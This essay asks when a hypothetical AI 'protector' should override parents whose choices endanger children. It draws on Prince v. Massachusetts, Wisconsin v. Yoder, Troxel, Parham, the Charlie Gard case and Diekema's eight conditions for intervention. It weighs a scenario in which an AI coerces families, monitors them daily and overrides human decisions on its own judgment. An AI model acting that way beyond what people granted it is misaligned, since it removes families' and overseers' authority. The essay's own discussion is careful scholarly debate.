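# When an AI Protector Should Overrule Parents Who Put Their Children at Risk

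## Why children are the hard case for a protective AI

An AI protector is a hypothetical advanced AI that has the duty and the power to keep people from serious harm. Under the proposed bargain, people accept its power because it would prevent catastrophes, and in return it leaves adults free to risk their own lives. Adults may, for example, climb a cliff without a rope or refuse chemotherapy for cancer. The AI protector may warn them and argue with them, but it may not force them.

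The bargain works for adults because the person who chooses the risk also bears it. When someone endangers other people, as a drunk driver does, the AI protector can step in without breaking its word. Children fit neither case, because the child bears the result of the parent's choice, but somebody has to choose for a two-year-old and almost every choice carries some risk. The AI protector would have to forbid trampolines and most car journeys if it treated each of those risks as an attack on a third party. But it can't treat the family as a single person either, because it would then stand by while a child died of a decision she had no part in. So it needs a rule for when to overrule parents, which means preventing or reversing a decision about a child against the parent's will. Advice and persuasion do not count as overruling.

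Parents put their children at risk in very different ways, as three invented families show. In the first, a six-year-old girl is losing blood after a road accident, and her parents, who are Jehovah's Witnesses, refuse the transfusion that would almost certainly save her. In the second, the parents let their eight-year-old walk a mile home from school alone because they think the child ought to learn how. In the third, the parents are sending their thirteen-year-old son to an initiation rite where an elder circumcises the boys, far from any hospital. Boys have died at this rite, but the son wants to go because his friends will otherwise never treat him as a man.

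Little has been written on what an AI should do when parents put their children at risk. Judges, paediatricians and child protection workers have long faced the same cases, in which the state rather than an AI may overrule the parents, and most of the evidence comes from them.

### Dignity of risk

The adult half of the bargain is known in disability ethics as dignity of risk, the idea that respecting people includes letting them take risks with their own lives. The phrase goes back to Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the ordinary term of its day for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske wrote the article after a study tour of Sweden and Denmark.

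What Perske saw in Sweden startled him. Youth clubs in Stockholm took disabled members to unfamiliar parts of the city and expected them to find their own way home. Leaders would plan a day at an amusement park and then arrange to be "called away". In a workshop in Örebro, fifteen deaf and intellectually disabled young men ran heavy lathes. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it. American institutions, by contrast, had removed nearly all risk from their residents' lives. Perske wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and he thought this much protection stunted the residents and lowered them in other people's eyes.

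He asked for a "fair and prudent share" of normal risk, matched to what each person could manage, with the foreman's training taken into account. He did not argue that every risk is good for people.

In Perske's examples, the person who takes the risk is also the one who learns from it and earns respect. He did not argue that one person gains dignity when another runs the risk, so his idea does not carry over directly to parents. When parents refuse a transfusion for their daughter, they stay true to their God, but she may die. One could reply that she gains something too, because she belongs to the family and shares its faith. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about families and needs its own defense.

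The girl walking home from school is different because she does the walking herself and learns the route. Dignity of risk therefore supports letting her walk, whether the objection comes from an over-anxious parent or an overprotective AI. Perske tells a similar story. A severely disabled ten-year-old boy wandered from an institution into freezing woods, and two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search. It took some time for a staff member to get approval from superiors, but Ray and Elmer were then allowed to help and found the boy.

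### The state as parent

The state's claim to overrule parents rests on parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country"), the legal doctrine that the state may act as guardian of those who cannot protect themselves. The reference entry *Parens Patriae* traces the doctrine to the English king's prerogative to act as father of the country. American courts have applied it most to children and to people with mental illness. An AI protector would be claiming much the same authority, though no legislature has granted it to an AI.

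Two American cases of the 1920s set limits on that office. In 1919, with anti-German feeling still high after the war, Nebraska barred schools from teaching in any language but English and from teaching modern foreign languages to children who had not passed the eighth grade. The state prosecuted Robert Meyer for teaching a ten-year-old at a Lutheran school to read German. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). The justices held that constitutional liberty includes the right to "establish a home and bring up children", and that nobody had shown that knowing German was harmful. They granted that a state may go very far to improve its citizens. But they cited Plato's proposal that the guardians of his ideal city hold their children in common, and Sparta's practice of moving boys into barracks at seven, and said that no American legislature could impose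 such measures without violating the Constitution.

Oregon went further than Nebraska. In 1922, its voters passed a law requiring nearly all children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools, which would have closed the private ones. The state's lawyers invoked the strongest form of parens patriae, claiming "unlimited supervision and control" over what minors do. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state, writing that "the child is not the mere creature of the State." Oregon kept the power to inspect schools, require every child to attend one, and require certain subjects.

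Neither case involved a child in danger. Nebraska and Oregon wanted to produce better citizens, and the justices ruled that this goal did not justify overriding parents. The same reasoning extends to an AI protector. Even if it could raise children more wisely than their parents, it would have no right to do so without evidence of harm.

Meyer and Pierce are still in use. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Californian parents whose children's schools would not tell them about a gender transition unless the child agreed. *Here Are 7 Key Quotes from the U.S. Supreme Court*, from the Thomas More Society, whose lawyers were on the winning side, includes the Court's statement that parents, not the state, have "primary authority" over upbringing and education. The Institute for Justice objects in *Substantive Due Process is Back on the Menu* that this is a modern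 reading of Meyer and Pierce, because the challengers were not parents. They were a teacher in Meyer and schools in Pierce, but the justices rested both rulings partly on the liberty of parents.

### Prince v. Massachusetts

The leading case on parents who expose a child to risk for religious reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (Rutledge, 1944), which began with a nine-year-old on a street corner. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, lived in Brockton with her two young sons and the nine-year-old, her niece Betty Simmons, who was in her legal custody. Every week Prince went out to distribute the magazines *Watchtower* and *Consolation*. She had let the children do so too, and the school attendance officer, Mr Perkins, had warned her about it.

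Prince did not usually take the children at night. On the evening of 18 December 1941 they asked to come, she refused, they cried, and she gave in. Betty stood about twenty feet from her aunt, holding up magazines and carrying a canvas shoulder bag marked with the price, five cents a copy. Nobody took one. Shortly before 8:45, Perkins arrived and gave them five minutes to leave. Prince would not tell him the girl's name. She said, "No creature has a right to interfere with God's commands," and then took Betty home to bed.

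Massachusetts law barred boys under twelve and girls under eighteen from selling magazines or other goods in a street or public place. It also punished any adult who supplied the goods or let a child in their care do the work. The state courts convicted Prince on both counts and imposed moderate fines. They had settled that Betty was selling and working under state law, so the Supreme Court only had to decide whether the Constitution allowed the state to apply the law in this case. Prince relied on freedom of religion, supported by her right as a parent.

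Rutledge began with the points in her favour. Citing Pierce, he wrote that the care of a child belongs first to the parents, and he accepted that there is a private realm of family life that the state cannot enter. But he held that the state may still regulate the family. As parens patriae it already made children attend school and restricted their labour, and a parent could not cancel that authority by giving a religious reason.

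Prince reasonably answered that nobody had shown that Betty came to any harm and that other children were legally out shopping on the same streets. Rutledge conceded that a similar ban on adults would be unconstitutional, but he held that the state's power over children is "broader than over like actions of adults", because a democracy depends on children growing up healthy and because streets pose dangers to them that they do not pose to adults. Preaching to strangers can provoke scenes that even adults find hard to handle, and an aunt standing nearby makes such trouble less likely but cannot rule it out. He therefore upheld the convictions without finding that Betty had been hurt or was about to be. Shulman (2012), in *Who Owns the Soul of the Child?*, interprets the decision to mean that Massachusetts needed only a legitimate purpose and a reasonable way of pursuing it, and did not have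 to use the least restrictive means, the mildest intervention that would prevent the harm.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He thought the Court should have put the burden of proof on the state, which must show a "grave, immediate, substantial" danger to justify restricting religious practice. In his view, Massachusetts had offered only general worries about child labour, while Betty was on an orderly street corner with her guardian, of her own free will. Mobs had beaten Jehovah's Witnesses and officials had revived forgotten ordinances to use against them, and he feared that the child labour law would be used against them too.

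Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justices Roberts and Frankfurter, agreed that the convictions should stand but rejected Rutledge's reasoning. The year before, the Court had held that selling religious tracts in the street deserves the same protection as worship in church. Jackson argued that if the state could still keep children from selling tracts under that ruling, it could also keep them from church by citing their health or welfare. He saw no clear limit to the majority's "line based on age" and would have drawn the line by activity instead. He thought worship among believers should be almost completely free, but that raising money from the public was "Caesar's affairs" and the state could regulate it at any age.

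Eight of the nine justices upheld the convictions, but only five accepted the reasoning. Rutledge answered Jackson in his closing paragraph: "Our ruling does not extend beyond the facts the case presents." He wrote that all other religious training of children remained as it was.

### What the Court decided and what it only remarked

The decision held only that a state may apply a general child labour law to a child who sells religious magazines in the street, even with her guardian beside her. Two remarks that Rutledge made in passing have been much more influential than that holding.

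One concerns vaccination. In listing the limits on parents, he wrote that a parent can no more claim freedom from compulsory vaccination for the child on religious grounds than for himself, and that religious liberty does not include exposing a child to "ill health or death". He cited *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) for the vaccination point, but that case concerned a five-dollar fine for residents who refused smallpox vaccination and was not decided on religious freedom grounds. Nobody in *Prince* had refused a vaccine either, yet later judges relied heavily on the passage. When the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the state's school vaccine rules, Courthouse News reported the sentence as what *Prince* "holds". *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, describes vaccination as the Supreme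 Court's standard example of where religious liberty ends, and argues that an unexplained order of December 2025 has put that in doubt. The Second Circuit was not persuaded, and in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) it again upheld New York's law, which has no religious exemption.

In his other remark, the famous one, Rutledge wrote that "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves," but that it does not follow that they may make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose. This is nearly the AI protector's bargain, which makes an exception for children already attached. The remark fits this case oddly, because Betty risked only staying up late that evening. Rutledge also did not say how much danger a child must face before outsiders may act.

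In Prince v. Massachusetts, the Court allowed the state to act on a slight and speculative risk, but the state's action was also slight. It fined Betty's guardian a small amount under a rule that covered every child in Massachusetts, and it did not take Betty away. An AI protector that adopted the Court's low bar for danger but ignored how mild the penalty was would follow a far more intrusive rule than the one the Court approved.

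Shulman instead objects that the justices never properly considered Betty herself. The trial court had excluded testimony that she expected "everlasting destruction at Armageddon" if she failed to preach. Murphy took her wish to preach as freely formed, and no justice asked whether a nine-year-old who believed such a thing was in a position to choose. Shulman thinks this was the real risk to her, and that the justices missed it because they took for granted that parents may form their children's beliefs. His argument would also apply to most religious upbringing, which starts before a child can weigh it.

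The dispute over Betty Simmons includes the main views on when anyone, human or machine, may overrule a parent. Sarah Prince held that the decision belongs to the family, a position that gained ground when the Court exempted Amish parents from compulsory high school in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Rutledge and Murphy both let outsiders judge the child's welfare but disagreed about how much danger those outsiders must show. A harm threshold, meaning a minimum level of serious risk, is meant to settle that disagreement. Shulman would start with the child and ask what Betty wanted, how she had come to want it, and whether she would still be free to want something else at twenty.

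## The case for leaving the decision to parents

Sarah Prince believed that officials had no part in deciding what Betty did. Most defenders of parental authority don't go that far, but they have four good arguments for letting parents make the final decision on most things. Parents know and love their children. Family life needs some freedom from supervision. A free society needs families that raise children in different ways. And parents may have a right of their own to bring up their children, which doesn't depend on the other three arguments.

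"Parents know best" is a strong argument against a caseworker who visits twice a year and knows much less about a child than her mother does. The argument is weaker when the outsider is an AI that has learned all of paediatrics and can read the child's medical records. We therefore need to ask whether each argument for leaving the decision to parents would still hold if the outsider knew more than they do, a question judges and philosophers have seldom had to consider.

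### Parents know and love their children

In the 1970s, Georgia let parents commit a child to a state mental hospital without a hearing if the hospital's superintendent agreed that the child needed to be there. At one hospital, the children present in December 1975 had been there for an average of 456 days. A federal court found that 46 children belonged in less restrictive places, such as group homes, but Georgia didn't have these available. The court ruled that a child was entitled to a hearing before an impartial tribunal.

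The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that ruling in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979). The majority wrote that the law presumes that parents have the maturity and experience a child lacks, and that "natural bonds of affection" lead them to act in the child's best interests. They granted that some parents disprove this presumption by abusing or neglecting their children, but thought this was a reason for caution, not for giving officials authority over all parents. They added that a decision does not pass to the state just because the child dislikes it or it carries risks, since both could be true of taking out a child's tonsils.

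The justices still required a check on parents. As the reference entry *Parham v. J.R.* explains, a neutral fact-finder must interview the child and decide whether she meets the standard for admission, though a doctor may do this informally. In a partial dissent, Justice William Brennan agreed that not every child needs a hearing before being admitted, but objected that the majority had put off deciding what procedures children are owed after admission.

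This year, in its interim ruling in Mirabelli, the U.S. Supreme Court cited Parham for a parent's right not to be shut out of decisions about a child's mental health. One couple in that case learned from a doctor, only after their daughter had attempted suicide, that she had been living as a boy at school. The school knew but had not told them. An AI protector that detects a danger the parents have missed can often tell them about it.

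The philosopher Hugh LaFollette challenged the presumption in favour of parents in *Licensing Parents* (1980). Society requires a licence to drive or practise medicine because these activities can harm other people, they require competence to do safely, and there are reasonably reliable ways to test that competence. LaFollette argued that raising children meets the same conditions, and he pointed out that adoption agencies already screen would-be parents. He wanted to exclude only those likely to abuse or neglect a child.

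The usual reply is that no test can identify such parents in advance, and that mistakes would punish people who have done nothing wrong. Adoption is also an imperfect comparison, because an adoption agency finds a home for a child who needs one, while a licensing board would keep a child from her birth parents. An advanced AI might one day provide the reliable test LaFollette needed, but his proposal only determines who may be a parent and leaves licensed parents to make their own decisions. The Jehovah's Witnesses whose daughter is bleeding may be loving and capable in everything except the decision that could kill her, so they would probably have passed the test.

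Most of this argument depends on what parents know. The Parham majority added that neither officials nor federal courts are equipped to review parents' medical decisions. That was a fair description of officials in 1979, but it may not apply to an advanced AI. Parents have no advantage in judging whether a fever will turn into meningitis, but they are better placed to know whether their own eight-year-old panics at a busy road. An AI that had spent years around her might learn this about her too. Parents' affection looks harder to replace, but the majority relied on it as a reason to expect good decisions. That reason would be weaker if an outsider made better decisions and people could trust its motives as much as a mother's.

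### Family life without a supervisor

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that children should be raised by parents, rather than by well-run institutions, because the relationship between parent and child produces "familial relationship goods", which people need in order to flourish and cannot easily get elsewhere. Swift explains how this works in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*. A child learns self-control and empathy by identifying with an adult who has authority over her and makes her feel loved. For her to identify with him, the adult must act with some spontaneity and show her who he is. Swift imagines a parent who chooses supper and bedtime stories by following an official child-raising manual. Even if the supper is excellent, the child is unlikely to become attached to someone who is carrying out instructions.

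So parents need some discretion that nobody monitors. A protective AI could take that away even if it almost never intervenes, because it might have to watch the family every day to catch one dangerous decision in ten years. Parents who know that something is assessing each bedtime may start to behave like the parent with the manual. Brighouse and Swift's argument applies directly to AI surveillance, though they weren't writing about it.

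This argument is much weaker against a single intervention to rescue a child. Swift concedes that impersonal officials could meet some of children's needs, including protection from physical danger. He also thinks that a parent who gives medicine on a doctor's instructions can still be acting out of love. A family can stay close after a court-ordered transfusion, though the parents in this case might feel that the order had damned their daughter, which would be hard to live with.

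Brighouse and Swift (2015), in *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, accept that the argument gives parents fewer rights than they usually claim, only the minimum that the relationship requires. Swift would let a father take his daughter to church so that she knows what matters to him, but not use his authority to make her a believer. Many parents would think this forbids the most important thing they do. Stroud (2015), in *Egalitarian Family Values?*, praises Brighouse and Swift for taking parents' interests and family love seriously, but argues that their egalitarian framework keeps them from giving either its full weight. Ferracioli (2015), in *Why the Family?*, objects that the interests they rely on do not fit every stage of family life or every culture.

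The argument holds even if parents know no more than anyone else. The story a father chooses need not be the best one available, as long as he chooses it himself. Swift imagines a proposal to ban parenting in a world where robots raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better. He thinks people could reasonably refuse, because raising a child adds so much to an adult's life. But he uses this adult interest only to explain why people may become parents. In his view, which decisions they may then make depends on what the child needs from the relationship.

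### Families that raise children differently

In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), the political theorist William Galston defends expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own sense of what gives life meaning. Swift cites him for the view that raising one's children is part of this freedom. People disagree deeply about how to live, and a state that made every family raise children in the same way would be settling those disagreements by force.

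The U.S. Supreme Court considered this argument in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but three Amish parents stopped sending their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, after the eighth grade. The Amish accepted eight years of school because their children had to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because, in their view, it taught competition and worldly success at the age when children should be learning farm and household work and preparing for adult baptism. Their lawyer proposed a compromise used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent refused, and the county court fined each parent $5.

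Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices who took part, ruled for the Amish. He held that only an interest of the highest order could override a religious practice so central to their lives, and that one or two more years of school would do little for anyone. The trial record showed no crime, no unemployment and no reliance on public assistance among the Green County Amish. Burger warned against assuming that the majority is right and the Amish are wrong. He added that religious orders living apart from the world had preserved important parts of Western civilisation through the Middle Ages.

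Burger also kept the ruling narrow. A family that rejected high school for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau rejected the values of his time, would have lost. He thought few other religious groups could match the evidence the Amish had offered, including their three centuries of history as a community. The state could still set reasonable standards for their vocational training. Citing *Prince*, he accepted that the state may limit parents whose decisions endanger a child's health or safety, so *Yoder* does not support parents who refuse a transfusion for their child. Justice Byron White joined the ruling but found the question close. He wrote that it would have been a very different case if the Amish had refused all schooling, since some of their children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists.

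The U.S. Supreme Court now uses the case more freely. In *Mirabelli*, it relied on the case, through *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), to protect religious parents who object to a school's gender policies, without requiring them to show three centuries of separate community life.

Justice William O. Douglas thought that his colleagues in 1972 had failed to consider the children's views. Frieda Yoder was the only child who had testified, and she said that her religion was the sole reason she had stopped going to school. Douglas therefore voted for her father. He dissented as to Miller and Yutzy because nobody had asked their children, Barbara and Vernon, what they wanted. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish, and that the ruling put the child's future at risk, not the parents'. He wanted new hearings and thought they would not be very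 difficult to hold, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin.

Burger answered that the state had prosecuted the parents without claiming they were keeping unwilling children at home, and he left that conflict for another case. He also found no specific evidence that people were leaving the Amish, but Douglas cited a 30 per cent loss in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. School Finance 101's *Not the Mere Creature of Anyone* (2026) makes a similar complaint to Douglas's, objecting that in a century of schooling cases the Court has almost never asked what the child is owed.

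Douglas found the weak point in the argument from diversity. A country with both Amish farms and physics departments is more varied than one with only one of them, but Barbara Miller benefits from that variety only if she can choose within it. White at least addressed this problem, concluding that Wisconsin had not shown that leaving school after eighth grade would stop her from learning more later.

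Burger's warning about the majority depends on nobody being able to be sure which way of life is best, so it would lose its force if a very knowledgeable AI could be sure. Galston's defence would survive, because people can have a claim to live by their own convictions even when they are mistaken. AI also adds a new reason to leave the decision to parents. The justices in Pierce denied that a state may "standardize its children", and American states at least differ from one another. A single AI that overruled parents everywhere by the same values would standardise children far more thoroughly than Oregon tried to, and it would repeat any mistake in every family at once.

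### A right that belongs to the parents

Tommie Granville had two daughters with Brad Troxel, who died by suicide in 1993, after the couple separated. His parents asked a court for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer with the girls. Granville was willing to give them one day a month. Washington law let anyone request visits at any time, and let a judge grant them whenever they might serve the child's best interest. The judge ordered one weekend a month, a week in the summer and four hours on each grandparent's birthday. When he explained the summer week, he said he had enjoyed such weeks as a boy.

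In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), six justices sided with Granville, the mother, but did not agree on a single opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, reasoned that because nobody had called Granville an unfit mother, a judge must give her decision special weight and may not replace it merely because he thinks he has a better one. Justice David Souter added that a parent's choice is more than a default that holds until the government makes its own. He thought it would be strange to let a judge pick a child's companions because the judge considered himself more enlightened than the child's mother. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, believed that parents have a right to direct their children's upbringing, but that the Constitution gives judges no power to enforce it against the legislature.

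Swift cites the legal philosopher Charles Fried for the view that parents' right to decide for their children follows from the parents' own religious freedom, because bringing up a child in one's faith is part of practising it. The law professor James Dwyer rejects any argument of this kind in *Parents' Religion and Children's Welfare* (1994). He holds that nobody has a right to control another person's life, and that the law recognises no such right over adults. For example, the guardian of an adult with severe dementia has powers in order to look after her, and may not use them to make her live by the guardian's religion. Dwyer would give parents a legal privilege to raise their children, limited by the children's interests, and would rely on the children's own rights to keep the state from interfering badly. Swift agrees with much of this, and compares children today to women in the fairly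 recent past, whose claims to liberty and equality went unrecognised.

Dwyer has some historical support. Locke held that parents have authority because children need care. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whom the Parham majority cited on natural affection, derived parents' power from their duties. Shulman, the critic of Prince, argues from this tradition that parents hold their authority in trust, on condition that they use it for the child's welfare. But Roman law once let a father kill his child, and Blackstone also called parental power partly a recompense for the parent's trouble.

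Defenders of parents can accept that parents hold their authority in trust for the child and still argue that parents should make most decisions. A court ordinarily replaces a trustee for a breach of duty, not because it would have invested the money differently. Justice John Paul Stevens took a similar position in his Troxel dissent. He argued that the child has interests of her own and that even a fit parent can treat her "like a mere possession", but he kept a strong presumption in the parent's favour.

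A further, practical reply to Dwyer is that a four-year-old cannot sue the state when it interferes with her family, so an adult must assert her rights for her. How far parents may do this is now before the Supreme Court in *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson*. Laird (2026), writing for a Catholic education group in *Who's in Charge of Children*, says the Washington law at issue requires youth shelters to notify parents when a minor arrives, except in cases involving a gender transition. The American Center for Law and Justice, which has filed a brief for the parents, reports in *The Left's War on Parental Rights Reaches the Supreme Court* that the case depends on standing, meaning whether these parents may bring the lawsuit.

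If parents have a right of their own, it does not depend on knowing more than anyone else. An adult may refuse chemotherapy even though her oncologist knows far more about cancer than she does. But that right is over her own body. Granville was claiming a right over her two daughters, in a dispute about weekends with their grandparents. O'Connor left open whether a state must always show harm to the child before it orders visits against a fit parent's wishes.

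## Two tests for overruling parents: best interests and serious harm

Doctors and judges have argued for decades over the question O'Connor left open, mostly in cases involving sick children, and they usually choose between two tests. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker asks which available option is best for the child. Under a harm threshold, parents may choose a less than ideal option, and outsiders may overrule them only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.

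The six-year-old who needs a transfusion would get it under either test, but the tests can give different answers about the eight-year-old who walks home from school. Suppose an AI protector works out that she would do slightly better if an adult walked with her for one more year. Taken literally, the best interests standard would require the protector to overrule her parents, while a harm threshold would require it to leave the decision to them unless the route was very dangerous.

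### Best interests and the Charlie Gard case

English courts settle disputes about a child's medical treatment according to the child's best interests. In 2017, the parents of Charlie Gard, a critically ill baby at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, wanted a treatment that his doctors thought was against his interests. They argued that the High Court could not decide the matter unless their choice would cause him significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and called the child's best interests "the established yardstick", as Archard, Cave and Brierley recount in *How should we decide how to treat the child* (2023).

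English law has a harm threshold for taking children into care. Under the Children Act 1989, a court cannot make a care order unless a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of inadequate parental care or control. Critics say courts should, for consistency, apply the same threshold in medical disputes. Archard and colleagues answer that a care order can deprive parents of their rights over a child for years, while a ruling on treatment settles a medical question, usually about a child whose parents came to the doctors for help.

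The Court of Appeal also accepted two practical arguments from the barrister Katie Gollop. A harm threshold would bring more cases to court, because parents would try to show that an inferior therapy would not cause significant harm. It would also clash with professional guidance that lets doctors stop prolonging the life of a child too ill to benefit from living longer. It is hard to say that a ventilator harms a child who feels nothing, even if he may gain nothing from it. Gollop has since argued, with Sarah Pope, that to get a hearing, doctors would have to accuse devoted parents of harming their child. In 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the government had commissioned to study these disputes, found no compelling reason to change the law.

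Archard and colleagues also argue that if parents and doctors prefer different treatments and neither is seriously harmful, a harm threshold does not determine whose choice should prevail. The parents' choice prevails only if we add a presumption in their favour, and Archard and colleagues think the usual reasons for that presumption are weak. A mother knows what her son likes and fears, but she may not know which treatment will help him, and love can cloud her judgement. They quote a judge in another case who wrote of "the flattering voice of hope". This is a good reply to the claim that parents know best, but a weaker one to the argument that families need some freedom from supervision.

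The best-known defender of best interests, the philosopher Loretta Kopelman, reads the standard less literally. Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, quotes her as conceding that the literal standard demands "the absolute best outcome" for the child, regardless of anyone else. Kopelman thinks the standard really requires people to focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives, "taking into account how our lives are woven together". According to Nair, Savulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Settling for second best*, her version lets the state displace parents only when a child has suffered serious harm or is in danger of it, and officials then use best interests to decide what to do. Her version therefore already uses a harm threshold to decide when to intervene. Saunders thinks a standard that does not require the best should have another name.

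English judges and doctors also apply the best interests test less strictly than its name suggests. Judges consider a child's social and psychological welfare as well as her health, and doctors may accept a medically second-best treatment because the child would suffer if her parents stopped trusting the hospital. Birchley and colleagues, in *'Best interests' in paediatric intensive care*, found that clinicians were sympathetic to the interests of the whole family, while parents said they were thinking only of their child.

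English judges can use the best interests test without taking over family life because so few disagreements reach them. Archard and colleagues quote the barrister Victoria Butler-Cole, who says doctors tend to go to court only when they strongly believe that the parents' choice would be completely contrary to their duties to the child. An AI protector might review everyday decisions that never reach a judge, such as meals and bedtimes, and it could nearly always find a better option than the one the parents chose. If it applied the best interests test to everything it saw, it would have grounds to overrule nearly every parent every day.

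### Diekema's four objections

In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, the paediatrician Douglas Diekema (2004) made the case for a harm threshold that most later writers start from. He was writing about parents who refuse a treatment, whereas Charlie Gard's parents were asking for one. He raised four objections to using best interests to decide when the state may intervene.

His first point was that it is hard to say what is best for a child whose life is not at stake, as when parents refuse surgery for a cleft lip and palate. This is an odd example, since most people would agree that the surgery is best for the child but disagree about whether leaving the cleft alone is bad enough to justify forcing an operation. Anyone applying a harm threshold has to settle that question too.

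Diekema also objected that what is best for a child depends on values. Jehovah's Witnesses may believe that a transfusion would cost their daughter her salvation, and a judge applying the best-interests test still has to decide whose idea of her good should prevail. Medical interests also tend to overshadow all the others. A doctor who recommends chemotherapy for leukaemia may focus on the odds of survival and underrate months of sickness and disruption. English courts have partly addressed this problem by insisting on a broad view of welfare.

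Diekema's last objection is the most persuasive. Nobody requires parents to always do what is best for their children. The law does not make them pay for college or find the best elementary school. Diekema admitted that he put his own children at a small but measurable risk when he drove them to Starbucks for his morning coffee. Parents with several children cannot always do what is best for each of them, because the children's interests sometimes conflict.

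*Harm isn't all you need* (Wilkinson and Nair, 2016) concludes that not everything that ought to happen is a matter for the law. A father may be wrong to miss his daughter's school play for a football match, but that does not give anyone the right to make him attend. Parents might still be right to aim for their child's best interests, even if outsiders should use a different test to decide when to overrule them.

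### The eight conditions

Diekema would have doctors ask whether the parents' decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options. To explain what counts as serious, he drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who listed interests that people need whatever else they want from life. They include physical health, a normally functioning body, freedom from absorbing pain, minimal intellectual ability and emotional stability. Serious harm alone is not enough, however. Before the state forces treatment on a child, Diekema wanted it to meet eight conditions:

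1. The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so someone must act immediately to prevent it.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy and is therefore likely to work.
5. The treatment does not itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its benefits outweigh its burdens by significantly more than those of the parents' choice.
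6. No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents and being more acceptable to them.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

The bleeding six-year-old meets all eight conditions if no bloodless treatment would work in time. Diekema thought a diabetic child whose Christian Scientist parents refuse insulin meets them too. He also counted some harms short of death as serious. If parents refuse pain medication for a child with cancer because they fear it will kill him, Diekema thought doctors should first try methods the parents accept, such as hypnosis. If those fail, the state may make sure the child gets the drugs.

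The requirement that harm be imminent gives doctors and parents time to reach agreement. But it could keep an AI protector from acting in time on harm it foresaw years ahead, for instance from a disease that does its damage slowly but responds only to early treatment. It would be sensible to count harm as imminent once further delay would lose the chance to prevent it. Diekema reasoned this way about a boy with cancer, who could wait a few days for treatment but not much longer.

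Diekema also held that the parents' reasons should make no difference, so parents who refuse a transfusion because they fear tainted blood should get the same response as Jehovah's Witnesses. Moore and Caruso Brown disagree, arguing that a parent's reasons can point to a compromise and sometimes even change whether a decision is permissible. *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* (Kingsley and Derrington, 2025) discusses Moore and Caruso Brown's article. Several of the 17 commentaries on it raise the concern that considering parents' reasons would take attention away from the child. A doctor can avoid most of that danger by using the reasons to look for a solution but not to decide how much harm to tolerate.

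The condition that most parents would agree with the intervention matters especially for an AI. An AI protector might be right about a danger that ordinary parents do not yet recognise, but under this condition it could not act until it had persuaded them. The condition gives less protection to an unpopular minority, because most parents might approve of overruling people they dislike.

Two related proposals also let parents choose less than the best. The paediatrician Lainie Friedman Ross calls hers constrained parental autonomy. As Diekema describes it, parents may trade one child's interests for those of the family as long as they meet every child's basic needs. For example, they could spend their savings on one daughter's physiotherapy instead of the other's violin lessons. Ross says these needs include the skills, liberties and opportunities a child requires to become an adult who can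 make and pursue her own plans. Parents who kept a healthy child from learning to read would therefore fail her test, even if they never put the child in physical danger. The test fits less well for a child with a severe intellectual disability, who may never be able to make such plans.

The ethicist Lynn Gillam calls the range of decisions that belong to parents the "zone of parental discretion". Archard and colleagues quote her description of it as an "ethically protected space" in which "good enough" decisions stand until they would cause harm to the child. To apply it, doctors weigh the harm they expect from going along with the parents against the harm they expect from overruling them. The second harm is easy to forget, but a boy who needs weekly injections for a year will suffer if strangers hold him down for them while his mother objects. Diekema likewise counted damage to the family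 among the harms of intervening.

### Colin Newmark and Daniel Hauser

Colin Newmark, a young boy in Delaware, had Burkitt's lymphoma, and his Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival. The state's child protection agency wanted to authorise the treatment. In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the parents.

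Diekema applied his own conditions to the case. The refusal raised Colin's risk of death from about 60 per cent to 100 per cent, so the harm was serious. It was also imminent, since a delay of more than a few days would reduce his chances. Chemotherapy was the only proven treatment, and nobody had found a gentler one. But intervention failed the net benefit condition. The judges called the chemotherapy "extremely risky, toxic and dangerously life-threatening", and decided that the chance it offered was too small to justify the harm of overriding his parents.

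It arguably failed on efficacy as well. Diekema treated that condition as met because nothing else would work against the tumour. But he wrote elsewhere in the paper that a forced treatment should have a high probability of success, and it is hard to call 40 per cent high.

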